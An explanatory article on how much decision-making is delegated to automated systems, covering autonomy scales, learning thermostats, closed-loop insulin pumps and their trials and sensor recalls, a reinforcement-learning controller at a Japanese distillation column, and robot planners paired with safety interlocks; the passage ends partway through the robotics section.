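# Autonomy and freedom of decision in deployed smart systems in homes, hospitals and factories

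## What it means to leave a decision to a machine

A growing number of devices in homes, hospitals and factories make choices that people used to make. A learning thermostat sets the temperature of a bedroom. An insulin pump calculates every few minutes how much insulin a person with diabetes should receive. A program uses a photograph of the back of the eye to decide whether a patient needs a specialist, and a controller in a chemical plant opens and closes valves through the night. Household assistants and mobile robots are more recent examples.

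Automation is the older word for leaving a decision to a machine. The FAA, in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, used it for any device or system that does by itself a job a human formerly did. Autonomy is a newer word with a looser meaning. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, define it as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives without human operational control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design choice, the extent to which a designer has built a piece of software to run without its user's involvement. The word "agent", now common for programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, has no settled definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even OpenAI and Anthropic stress different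 properties when they define it.

It helps to distinguish what a system can do, what someone has permitted it to do, and who is responsible for the outcome. *Discretion* is the set of choices a system is permitted to make and carry out without asking a person first. *Operating limits* are the bounds of range, place, task or type of case that a person fixes in advance and within which the system may decide. If a resident lets a thermostat choose any temperature between 16 and 22°C, the thermostat has discretion over temperature, and those two figures are its operating limits. The boiler may be able to heat the house to 30°C, but that capability doesn't change the thermostat's discretion or its limits.

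### The four steps of a decision

Early work on automation divided tasks between people and machines according to which did them better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what "men are better at" (improvising, exercising judgment, perceiving patterns) and what "machines are better at" (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, reasoning deductively). Machines have since overtaken people at several of the skills on the human side, but the list's deeper fault is that it assigns each task entirely to one or the other.

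Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can delegate each stage separately. Suppose a hospital patient is on a drug that the kidneys clear. An analyser measures a blood sample, software flags that kidney function is falling, a physician chooses a lower dose, and an infusion pump delivers it. Machines do every stage except the choice. In a factory, by contrast, a scheduling program can choose which part comes next, while a worker picks it up and fits it.

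The stages are separable, but they affect one another. If alarm software in a control room shows the operator three of forty active alarms, the operator still chooses what to do, but on the basis of the three selected at the interpreting stage. It therefore matters which stages a machine has taken over as well as how many. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage its own level of automation, so their model describes a system by a profile of four levels. They wanted designers to judge a profile first by its effects on the people working with the system, because automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

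### The ten-level scale and the five user roles

The levels come from an earlier study, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), of remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. A person on the surface and a computer had to divide the work between them. Parasuraman and colleagues restated the scale as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
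|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or leaving it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Saying yes or no |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | A veto, while the time lasts |
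| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | Learning of some actions |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The important change comes between level 5, where the computer acts only if a person agrees, and level 6, where it acts unless a person objects. From level 7 upwards, the computer's power to act stays much the same, and the levels differ in how much the person finds out. The numbering also varies between versions of the scale. Level 8 is full autonomy in an eight-level revision on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, but at level 8 of the ten-level list a person can still ask what the computer did.

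Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that its inventors never intended it to guide design. Many engineers used it for design anyway.

Feng and colleagues imagine one software agent, with fixed abilities and tools, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then change only the user's role. As an *operator*, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan, does some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time. A *consultant* reads the agent's plan and comments on it, and may pause the work but may be unable to take it over. An *approver* is involved only in high-consequence steps, and an *observer* watches and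 can do little more than use an emergency stop. Because the agent's abilities and tools stay the same, every difference between the five versions comes from a decision by its developer.

### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the same idea into a company procedure at ExxonMobil, whose businesses include chemical plants. They grade what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5, much as an employee who could do a job alone may still need a signature. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling on permission. They then ask whether the risk at a given level of permission is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. A system that is too risky even at A1, where a person starts every task by hand, goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay between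 A1 and A3. At A3, the software acts under the supervision of a person who either approves each action or can reverse or mitigate it. Their worked example is a data-engineering agent whose permission they set below its assessed capability, so they have not yet shown how the scheme would work for physical equipment such as a valve.

It also fits simple controllers badly. The table of capability levels gives C1 systems, which perceive or do low-level reasoning, no permission above A1. An ordinary thermostat is no more capable than that, yet it acts all day without being asked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their text that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which better explains why people are content to leave thermostats alone. Feng and colleagues make the point with a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the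 background, processing large volumes of sums.

As a system is given more permission to act, responsibility for its failures shifts from the person at the controls towards whoever set its operating limits. Zheng and colleagues describe a failure at A3 as an unwanted action that a supervisor may still contain. At A4, people set goals and constraints but no longer follow the steps, so failures tend to come from design or specification. At A5, the organisation has delegated the authority itself, and failures come from governance. The operating limits may be set by the *provider*, the company that makes the system, or the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The law has its own way of dividing duties between them.

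### What a single number leaves out

Porter and colleagues argue that any single ladder combines characteristics that vary independently. They score a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions: how loosely its makers specified it, how well it adapts, the breadth and depth of what it does, how varied its surroundings are, how much they change, and how independent it is of human intervention and of human oversight. This allows 6⁸, or 1,679,616, different patterns of scores. Car makers have found their own ladder too coarse, and use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for vehicles that fall between the official steps. Porter and colleagues accept that ladders have still been useful for comparing products and planning development.

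Three omissions matter most for a device in a home, a ward or a plant. One is the width of the operating limits. A controller that may move a valve only between 40% and 45% open and a controller that may move it anywhere can both be rated level 7, though the first can do far less harm. Porter's dimensions of breadth and environment capture much of this difference.

The scale also doesn't measure how many decisions a system makes between human checks. If a plant controller adjusts a flow once a second and an engineer reads the log at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the controller makes 43,200 decisions between checks. A fault that a person would notice at once in a system that acts twice a day can repeat thousands of times in the controller, with each repetition too small to raise an alarm.

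Actions also differ in reversibility, for which Porter's scheme has no dimension. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a software repository, where an engineer can restore the earlier version, with an agent that issues control commands to a chemical process, where nobody can restore the earlier state. If an action is irreversible, a supervisor can intervene only before it happens, however good the record is afterwards.

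Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the ladder puts human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line. This implies that more of one means less of the other, and it led designers to think they had to pick a point on the line. He puts them on separate axes instead, so that a surgical robot can be highly automated and also give the surgeon finer control. He reserves high automation with little human control for devices such as pacemakers and airbags, which must act too quickly to wait for a person, and says they need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use. His model is persuasive for tools that a skilled person is actively using, but it is less helpful for an insulin pump at night, when the wearer would like a lot of control but is asleep.

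### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

People oversee machines in three main ways, and the difference is one of timing.

Under *prior approval*, often called "human in the loop", a person must accept each decision before it takes effect. This is level 5 of the ten-level scale. Feng's approver decides only at certain steps, and the agent proceeds alone otherwise. Handing a case to a person in this way, because a rule or the system's own uncertainty requires it, is called *escalation*.

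Under *live supervision*, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The person steps in with an *override*, which cancels or replaces the system's decision. The system also needs a *fallback*, a simpler mode or manual procedure that takes over when someone stops the system or it fails. Under the FAA standard, automation should let users override it unless they do not have enough time to make a decision, an exception that covers much of what machines do.

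In *retrospective review*, a person checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. It is the only form that places no demand on anyone at the moment of decision. It can improve later decisions but cannot always undo those already made. It also needs a record, and nobody may read the one left by a system at level 8 or 9.

Some machines make decisions too often for even a diligent person to approve each one. A pump that adjusts a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At thirty seconds each, approving them would take the wearer two hours and twenty-four minutes a day and interrupt their sleep all night. Designers therefore tend to approve the limits once and leave the adjustments to the machine. They sometimes add an *interlock*, a simple, separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. The lock that keeps a self-cleaning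 oven shut above 600°F, one of Shneiderman's examples, similarly stops people from opening it when it is dangerously hot.

### Who does the overseeing

In a home, the person overseeing the system is usually a resident who has no training and did not seek the role. Residents go to work, sleep and have guests, so they cannot always watch the system, and whoever has the heating controls on their phone decides for everyone else in the house. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users of software agents were unsure what the agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Users of household devices that run on similar software are likely to be confused in the same way. However, residents can feel for themselves when a room is cold, so nobody has to report it.

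In a hospital, a licensed clinician decides what to leave to the machine. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians as the people who define a robot's task, choose how much autonomy it gets, judge whether its sensor data are clinically meaningful, and accept, revise or reject its recommendations. Nurses and technicians position the patient and notice discomfort that a robot may miss, and the patient can refuse. The review calls for records that show who started a task, who approved an escalation and who stepped in to rescue it. It describes how the work ought to be divided, and a busy clinic may not divide it so neatly. Unlike in the home, though, the clinician's licence attaches a name and a professional standard to the decision.

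The plant operator is trained on one particular installation, is paid to be present, and hands over to a colleague when the shift ends. The weakness of the job has been known since at least 1983, when the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of automated jobs that give operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Of the three overseers, the operator is the best prepared to take over, but may go for weeks without needing to.

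### Three devices at the same level

Suppose a thermostat learns a household's habits and sets the heating accordingly. An insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the wearer's background insulin every five minutes. A diagnostic program grades photographs of the retina in a clinic that screens 800 patients a month, and a doctor reviews a sample of the results at the end of the month. Each device is a 7 on the ten-level scale because it acts and then displays what it did.

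| | Thermostat | Insulin pump | Diagnostic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the machine performs | All four | All four | Interpreting and choosing |
| Operating limits | 16 to 22°C in one house | A maximum dose for one wearer | One disease, in images of adequate quality |
| Decisions between human checks | No fixed number; someone feels cold | 96 in eight hours of sleep | 800 in a month |
| Undoing a bad decision | Easy, after some discomfort | Nobody can take the insulin back; sugar counters it | Easy for a needless referral; a missed disease may progress first |
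| Usual overseer | Resident | Wearer, with a clinician who set the limits | Clinic staff |

The four-step profile separates the diagnostic program from the thermostat and the pump, because a technician takes the photograph and a member of staff books the appointment. The thermostat and the pump gather, interpret, choose and act in the same way, but their errors have different consequences. A wrong temperature makes someone uncomfortable for an hour, while a wrong dose goes on lowering blood sugar after the pump has stopped.

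Even the diagnostic program's 7 is open to argument. If its action is issuing a result, it acts by itself and then informs people. If the action that counts is the appointment, the same program has only made a suggestion, which is level 4. Many pumps that adjust background insulin on their own also propose a larger dose before a meal and wait for the wearer to press a button. That is level 5, so one pump works at two levels in a day.

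## Controllers that adjust heat, insulin and plant valves within set limits

Thermostats, insulin pumps and plant controllers work by feedback. The device measures something, compares the reading with a target, computes a correction, acts on it, and measures again. A simple thermostat with a target of 20°C, for example, switches the boiler on when the reading falls below 19.5°C and off when it passes 20.5°C. The gap between the two figures keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

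A learning thermostat sets the target in this loop itself, based on when residents turned the dial up or down in earlier weeks. It can also estimate how quickly the house warms, and so start the boiler at ten past six for a bedroom that should be warm by seven. The underlying loop and its operating limits stay the same, so a wrong guess leads to nothing worse than a chilly evening. In some homes the electricity utility can also change the target.

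Feedback lets a thermostat correct for open windows or extra guests without any data on them, because both affect the temperature it measures. However, the controller holds the *reading* at the target, and the reading may be wrong. A thermostat that hangs above a radiator and reads three degrees too warm will keep the room at 17°C while it displays 20°C, even if every other component works. Someone in the house can put on a jumper and move the thermostat, but the same kind of fault in an insulin pump can put the wearer in hospital.

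### Computing the correction

An on/off rule is too coarse for a drug or a chemical process, where the size of the correction matters as much as its direction. The usual industrial method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, dates to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky. It adds up three terms:

correction = P × error + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

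The error is the distance between the reading and the target. The first term responds to the current error. The second grows when a small error persists, as when a draughty window keeps a room half a degree too cold. The third responds to the direction in which the reading is moving, so that the controller eases off as the reading approaches the target. An engineer chooses the numbers P, I and D to set the strength of each response.

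*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* includes a two-term insulin controller, which uses the glucose error and its rate of change but not the integral. Suppose a person uses 40 units of insulin a day. A rule of thumb in the formula divides 1,500 by that daily total to estimate that one unit will lower their blood glucose by 37.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Their glucose is 60 mg/dL above target and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute. The controller adds 90 minutes' worth of that rise to the error, so the trend contributes more to the dose than the current level does. It divides the total, 150 mg/dL, by 37.5 to get four units. It then delivers insulin at a rate that would use up the four units in 90 minutes, or about 0.22 units in the next five minutes, on top of the normal background supply.

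Model predictive control works differently. The controller contains a mathematical model of the body or the plant. At each step it simulates many possible series of future doses, picks the series with the lowest predicted cost, delivers only the first dose, and starts again with a fresh reading. In its simplest form the cost is:

cost = sum over the coming steps of [(predicted glucose − target)² + w × (dose − usual dose)²]

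The weight w sets how heavily the calculation penalises departures from the usual dose. Engineers can also write limits directly into the calculation, so that it excludes any series that breaks them. Chemical plants often use a predictive model to set the targets and PID loops to move the valves towards them.

### From a glucose reading to a dose

An automated insulin delivery system has a pump, a program on the pump or a phone, and a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. Pumps from MiniMed (2026), a US manufacturer, adjust the dose every five minutes. The system from CamDiab, a company in Cambridge, England, does so every 8 to 12 minutes.

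The main difficulty is delay. Insulin under the skin goes on working for hours, so a controller that responded only to the current reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect, and would push glucose dangerously low. The program therefore keeps an estimate of the *insulin on board*, meaning the insulin from past doses that has yet to act. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* uses the estimate as a limit:

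insulin required = (glucose − reference glucose) ÷ correction factor

most the controller may add = insulin required − insulin on board

The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. With a reading of 200 mg/dL, a reference of 110 and a factor of 45, the person needs two units. If 1.5 units are still active, the controller may add at most half a unit above the background supply. If two or more are active, it may deliver only the background supply. The algorithm also caps each daytime dose at four times the usual background amount, however high the reading.

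*Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* describes a controller that also suspends insulin when glucose is below a minimum set by the patient or clinician, whatever the controller predicts. Pumps could suspend insulin automatically before they could dose it automatically. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 2009 experiment in which Bruce Buckingham's group used an algorithm that stopped background insulin for 90 minutes whenever it predicted that glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL within half an hour. The algorithm prevented 56% of the low-glucose episodes that the researchers had tried to induce with extra insulin. A later version stopped the insulin only if two or three of five prediction methods agreed.

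Clinicians can change how much an insulin pump can adjust doses on its own without changing its software. CamDiab's program has a default glucose target of 5.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), about 104 mg/dL, which clinicians can set between 4.4 and 11.0 mmol/L. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that clinicians raise the maximum background insulin rate on the twiist pump system so that the system can lower high glucose quickly, even in users who rarely take a dose at mealtimes.

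### Why meals are hard to delegate

Most automated insulin systems on the market are *hybrid closed loops*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says a typical one, Tandem's Control-IQ+, can raise, lower and suspend background insulin and give correction doses. Before eating, the user still enters an estimate of the carbohydrate in the meal, and the pump proposes a dose. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression from the user's perspective, and the table summarizes it.

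| Type of system | What the system takes on | What the user still manages |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with a sensor | Displays glucose | All dosing, and equipment faults |
| Low-glucose suspension | Withholds insulin when it predicts a low | High glucose, meals, exercise, equipment faults |
| Hybrid closed loop | Also raises insulin when glucose is high | Announcing meals and exercise; equipment faults |
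| Loop without meal announcement | Also covers meals | Exercise, changes in sensitivity to insulin, equipment faults |
| Loop without any announcement | Also covers exercise, stress and illness | Equipment faults |
| "Set and forget" | Runs for days at a time | Occasional equipment faults |

Hybrid systems control glucose well. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 319 people to Control-IQ+ or to their existing treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (*time in range*) rose from 48% to 64% on the hybrid system and from 51% to 52% on existing treatment.

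If the user doesn't announce a meal, a controller can respond only after glucose has begun to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, so someone who eats three times a day would have a meal missed about every three days. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. About 7% of detections were false, which can lead a pump to deliver insulin for food that nobody ate. Many of these results come from simulated patients.

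*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) had 20 adolescents each eat twelve standard breakfasts at home, with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. They announced six of the breakfasts to the pump and took the usual dose, and left the pump to manage the other six. Two hours after eating, glucose had risen by an average of 31 mg/dL with an announcement and 72 without. By four hours it was back near its starting point either way. After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose less in users of a PID pump (56 mg/dL) than in users of a predictive one (87). However, participants kept their own pumps, and the two groups wore different sensors, so the algorithms may not explain the whole gap.

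Faster insulin might help these systems control glucose. In *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 17 adults ate a meal without a mealtime dose while CamDiab's system controlled their insulin. Over eight hours, their glucose was in the target range 49.3% of the time with the faster insulin and 39.9% with the standard kind, a difference that could be chance in so small a group.

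### What happened in trials without announcements

*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* (Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a fully closed loop in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, whose insulin needs are unusually hard to predict. Each participant, recruited in Cambridge or Bern, spent 20 days on the loop and 20 days on their usual injections, in random order, with a break of two to four weeks in between. They lived at home and ate as they liked, and the program received no information about meals.

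Glucose was between 5.6 and 10.0 mmol/L (about 100 to 180 mg/dL) for 52.8% of the time on the loop and 37.7% on injections, a gain of more than three and a half hours a day. The researchers used this narrow range because low glucose is especially dangerous for people on dialysis. Kitsios and Trakatelli report these percentages for the more common range, which starts at 3.9 mmol/L, but the figures for that range were 57.1% and 42.5%. Glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L for well under 1% of the time in both periods. One participant had a severe episode of low glucose during the loop period, when the loop had been off for more than a day.

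The program also improved as it adapted to each person. Time in the target range rose from 36% on the first day to more than 60% by the end of the 20 days. However, two features of the trial favoured the loop. Research staff looked after the equipment and changed the tubing at dialysis sessions, which a clinic might not manage. The researchers also hid the sensor's readings from participants during the injection period, so the comparison mixes the effect of automatic dosing with the benefit of seeing one's own glucose. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* is the protocol for a larger trial in which both groups get a glucose sensor. The researchers aim to randomise 244 adults with type 2 diabetes and follow them for 26 weeks.

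*Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports a second crossover trial, in which 26 adults spent eight weeks on the automated loop and eight weeks on usual treatment. According to Kitsios and Trakatelli, participants' glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L for 66.3% of the time on the loop, against 32.3% on usual treatment. Participants worried more about low glucose while on the loop, although they did not have it for significantly longer.

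Type 1 diabetes is a harder test, because the body makes no insulin of its own to cover the controller's delays. The fairest comparison is between the same controller with and without announced meals. Lal and colleagues summarise preliminary results from the CLOSE-IT trial, which used open-source software that people with diabetes had developed for themselves. After adults had announced meals for 12 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to continue or stop announcing meals for another 12 weeks. Time in range was 69% for those who continued and 66% for those who stopped. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day.

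MiniMed's next algorithm, Vivera, lost more time in range when users stopped announcing meals. Bellini reports that 24 adults announced every meal for three weeks, then none, then only when they felt like it. Their time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%. Without announcements they were in range for about two hours less each day, with no increase in serious lows. These participants already controlled their diabetes tightly, and the phases always came in the same order. In *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, Boughton found a median time in range of 69.6% among 35,714 everyday users of CamDiab's hybrid system in 2024, so many people who are supposed to announce their meals do no better than the trial participants did without announcing any.

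### Fully closed loops on the market

A fully closed loop for type 1 diabetes is now on general sale in Europe. In *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026), CamDiab announced on 8 January that its notified body, an independent organisation that certifies medical devices for the European market, had approved a version that needs no carbohydrate counting or pre-meal insulin. According to mylife Diabetes Care, which sells the complete system, nearly 1,200 selected users had tried the feature, CamAPS Liberty, in early releases since May. General sales began in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September, in New Zealand and Australia later that month, and in Italy in October. In the United States, the FDA does not appear to have cleared a fully closed loop by early December 2026, and MiniMed still described its own as investigational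 in mid-November.

CamAPS Liberty is a mode that users turn on in the settings of a phone app, according to mylife Diabetes Care's *CamAPS Liberty* page. When the mode is off, the same app works as a hybrid loop. It is not for pregnant women or children under 13. With one confirmation, the user lets the program decide on mealtime insulin, and can withdraw that permission before the next meal. The app shades the hours when the mode was active, so a clinician can later compare results with and without it. When the companies first presented the feature, Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX* asked whether anything would return users to manual mode automatically, and what fallbacks the system had. The launch announcement answers neither question and gives no glucose results.

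People also disagree about the label. Some reserve "fully closed loop" for systems that need no user input at all, Lal and colleagues note, while others use it for any system without meal announcements, as CamDiab does. A roadmap that Brynn Marks and colleagues published in October 2026 would define the term partly by results, so removing meal announcements would not be enough to qualify. As Isaacs (2026) summarises it in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a fully closed loop must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity, and users must spend less than 1% of their time below 54 mg/dL. They must also spend more than 50% of their time between 70 and 140 mg/dL for the lowest class and more than 90% for the highest, and trials must measure distress and quality of life.

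### When the sensor is wrong

In September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that could read too high. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported two injuries and a risk of severe low glucose. Such a sensor could cause the same kind of error in a closed-loop controller as placing a thermostat above a radiator. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high and the target is 110, the controller will steer the wearer's true glucose towards 50 while the screen shows 110.

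The safeguards don't help much, because most of them use the same false reading. The pump won't suspend insulin while the displayed glucose is normal, and the allowance for insulin on board starts from the false figure, so it permits too much insulin. Only the cap on each dose is independent of the sensor. It slows the harm without limiting its extent, which gives the wearer more time to feel shaky and check.

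Sensors can also read too low. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors with this fault. By 7 January 2026 their maker, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with it. The FDA describes people making wrong decisions because of the readings, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, and does not mention pumps misdosing. A loop with the same readings would presumably cut off insulin by itself while true glucose climbed. The risk is realistic because the protocol for the 244-person trial pairs CamDiab's program with a FreeStyle Libre 3.

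The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever their sensor's reading doesn't match their symptoms. Only a separate measurement can expose a biased sensor, but this check depends on the wearer noticing something odd. Someone who no longer counts carbohydrates or approves doses has fewer occasions to notice.

Software can misinterpret readings even when the sensors work properly. In February 2025, Tandem began contacting customers about a defect in one version of its pump software. After a break in the connection to the sensor, the program could fill in the missing glucose trend incorrectly if the reading on either side of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. According to the FDA recall record, the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Another Tandem pump could falsely detect a motor fault and stop delivering insulin, which the FDA notes could lead to hospital treatment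 for high glucose. A stopped pump is therefore safe only for a short time, and the wearer needs a fallback within reach, usually a pen or syringe.

### A learned controller on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at the Yokkaichi plant in Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady, protect product quality, and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, this meant adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. PID and predictive control had not worked, particularly when rain or snow suddenly changed the outside temperature.

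In 2020 the plant, then part of the chemical company JSR, agreed to let Yokogawa try reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually favours the actions that score well. To avoid experimenting on the live process, Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the controller there. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says in Yokogawa (2023) that the design of the reward function, which sets the score, is the key to the method.

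The engineers then checked the controller against live data and past plant data, including how it would have handled past problems. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system, so every change had prior approval. One round every 15 minutes comes to about 17,500 approvals over that period, but operators were already adjusting these valves by hand, so checking the suggestions added little to their work.

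On 17 January 2022 the controller began to set the valves directly. It ran continuously for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Operators now watched the controller instead of approving its moves, and some found this uncomfortable. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Such moves would have been hard to tell from mistakes. The calls suggest that some operators were unsure whether they were allowed to stop the controller, although they were able to. Staff now say they are comfortable with it and learn from its unfamiliar moves.

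Fixed rules limited what the trained program could command, and it worked to a band of plus or minus 5% around the target level. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Engineers cannot test a learned controller in every situation, but they can test a rule that keeps a valve within a given range, and that rule holds whatever the program outputs. Like the insulin limits, it depends on reliable instruments.

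ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 and, counting from the first test, has used it in routine production for more than four years. The companies say it handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C and cut steam consumption by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses, let alone the plant.

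All of these figures come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which sells the technology, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Their accounts don't fully agree. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model stayed in use after maintenance work changed the plant, which is presented as a sign of robustness. According to Yokogawa's later case study, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The length of routine use is good evidence that the controller is dependable, because a company has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product. The steam saving is less certain because it comes from a comparison with an earlier period of manual operation. Alternating weeks of manual and AI control, as the insulin trials alternated treatments, would give a better estimate. ENEOS Materials hopes to repeat the result in its polymerisation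 process, which its staff expect to be harder.

### Many small decisions and one large one

CamDiab's program makes 120 to 180 decisions a day, compared with 288 for a pump that makes one every five minutes. If the ENEOS controller makes a round of decisions every 15 minutes, as the operators did, that comes to 96 rounds a day, or 3,360 over the 35-day test.

Small, frequent decisions have an advantage over large ones because each can draw on evidence about the last. If a dose was slightly too big, glucose falls a little further than predicted, and the next dose is smaller. Chance errors also tend to cancel. If each five-minute dose is off by 0.02 units, as often too high as too low, the total over eight hours of sleep (96 doses) will typically be off by about 0.2 units (0.02 × √96). For a person who uses 40 units a day, that shifts glucose by about 7 mg/dL. If every dose is 0.02 units too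 high, the total is 1.9 units too high, which lowers glucose by 72 mg/dL. A loop with an accurate sensor would correct this drift long before morning, but a biased sensor would make the loop create the drift and then maintain it.

Limiting each decision is not enough, because permitted decisions can add up. If the background insulin supply is one unit an hour and the cap is four times that rate, a controller could deliver 12 units in three hours without exceeding the cap. The allowance for insulin on board is meant to limit the total. In the distillation column, the band around the target liquid level has a similar purpose, since many small valve movements in the wrong direction would take the level outside it.

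A mealtime dose may be as large as several hours of background insulin, and it goes in all at once. This is a good reason to ask the user first, but asking doesn't remove the risk, because people misjudge their food. In Lo Presti's study, the adolescents spent 2.5% of the four hours after an announced breakfast with low glucose, and 0.4% after an unannounced one. After the unannounced breakfast, the loop responded more slowly and glucose went higher, but the loop had not given a large dose based on one estimate.

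Small decisions are also hard to judge one at a time. A clinician reading a pump's log cannot tell whether 0.22 units of insulin at 3.15 a.m. was right, so an agreement rate, the share of decisions that a reviewer endorses, means little here. Clinicians instead judge the whole night by time in range and time spent low, and plant engineers judge a month by liquid level, product quality and steam. If the results are poor, they change the target, the caps or the sensor, and most of the human responsibility lies in these few choices.

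## Robots that choose their own movements near people

A robot arm can badly injure someone in a single movement, whereas one small insulin dose rarely matters much. For decades, factories dealt with this danger by having robots repeat a fixed path inside a fence. Many newer robots work out their own path from camera images, so engineers can't check every movement beforehand, and manufacturers want these robots to work outside the fence. The usual solution is to have one program choose the movements and a separate interlock slow or stop the robot when they become dangerous.

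### The planner and the brake

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are an example of the part that chooses. An "embodied reasoning" model takes in the camera images, breaks an instruction into steps and judges when each step is complete. Another model turns each step into arm and hand movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version, breaks down that version's failures on long jobs such as sorting rubbish or packing a suitcase. It failed 22% of the time. The plan was wrong in 9% of cases, the movement failed in another 9%, and the system ended a step too early or too late in 4%. Most such failures are harmless, such as a sock left on the floor, and newer versions make fewer of them. Even so, a component with a failure rate measured in percent is a poor choice for protecting people.

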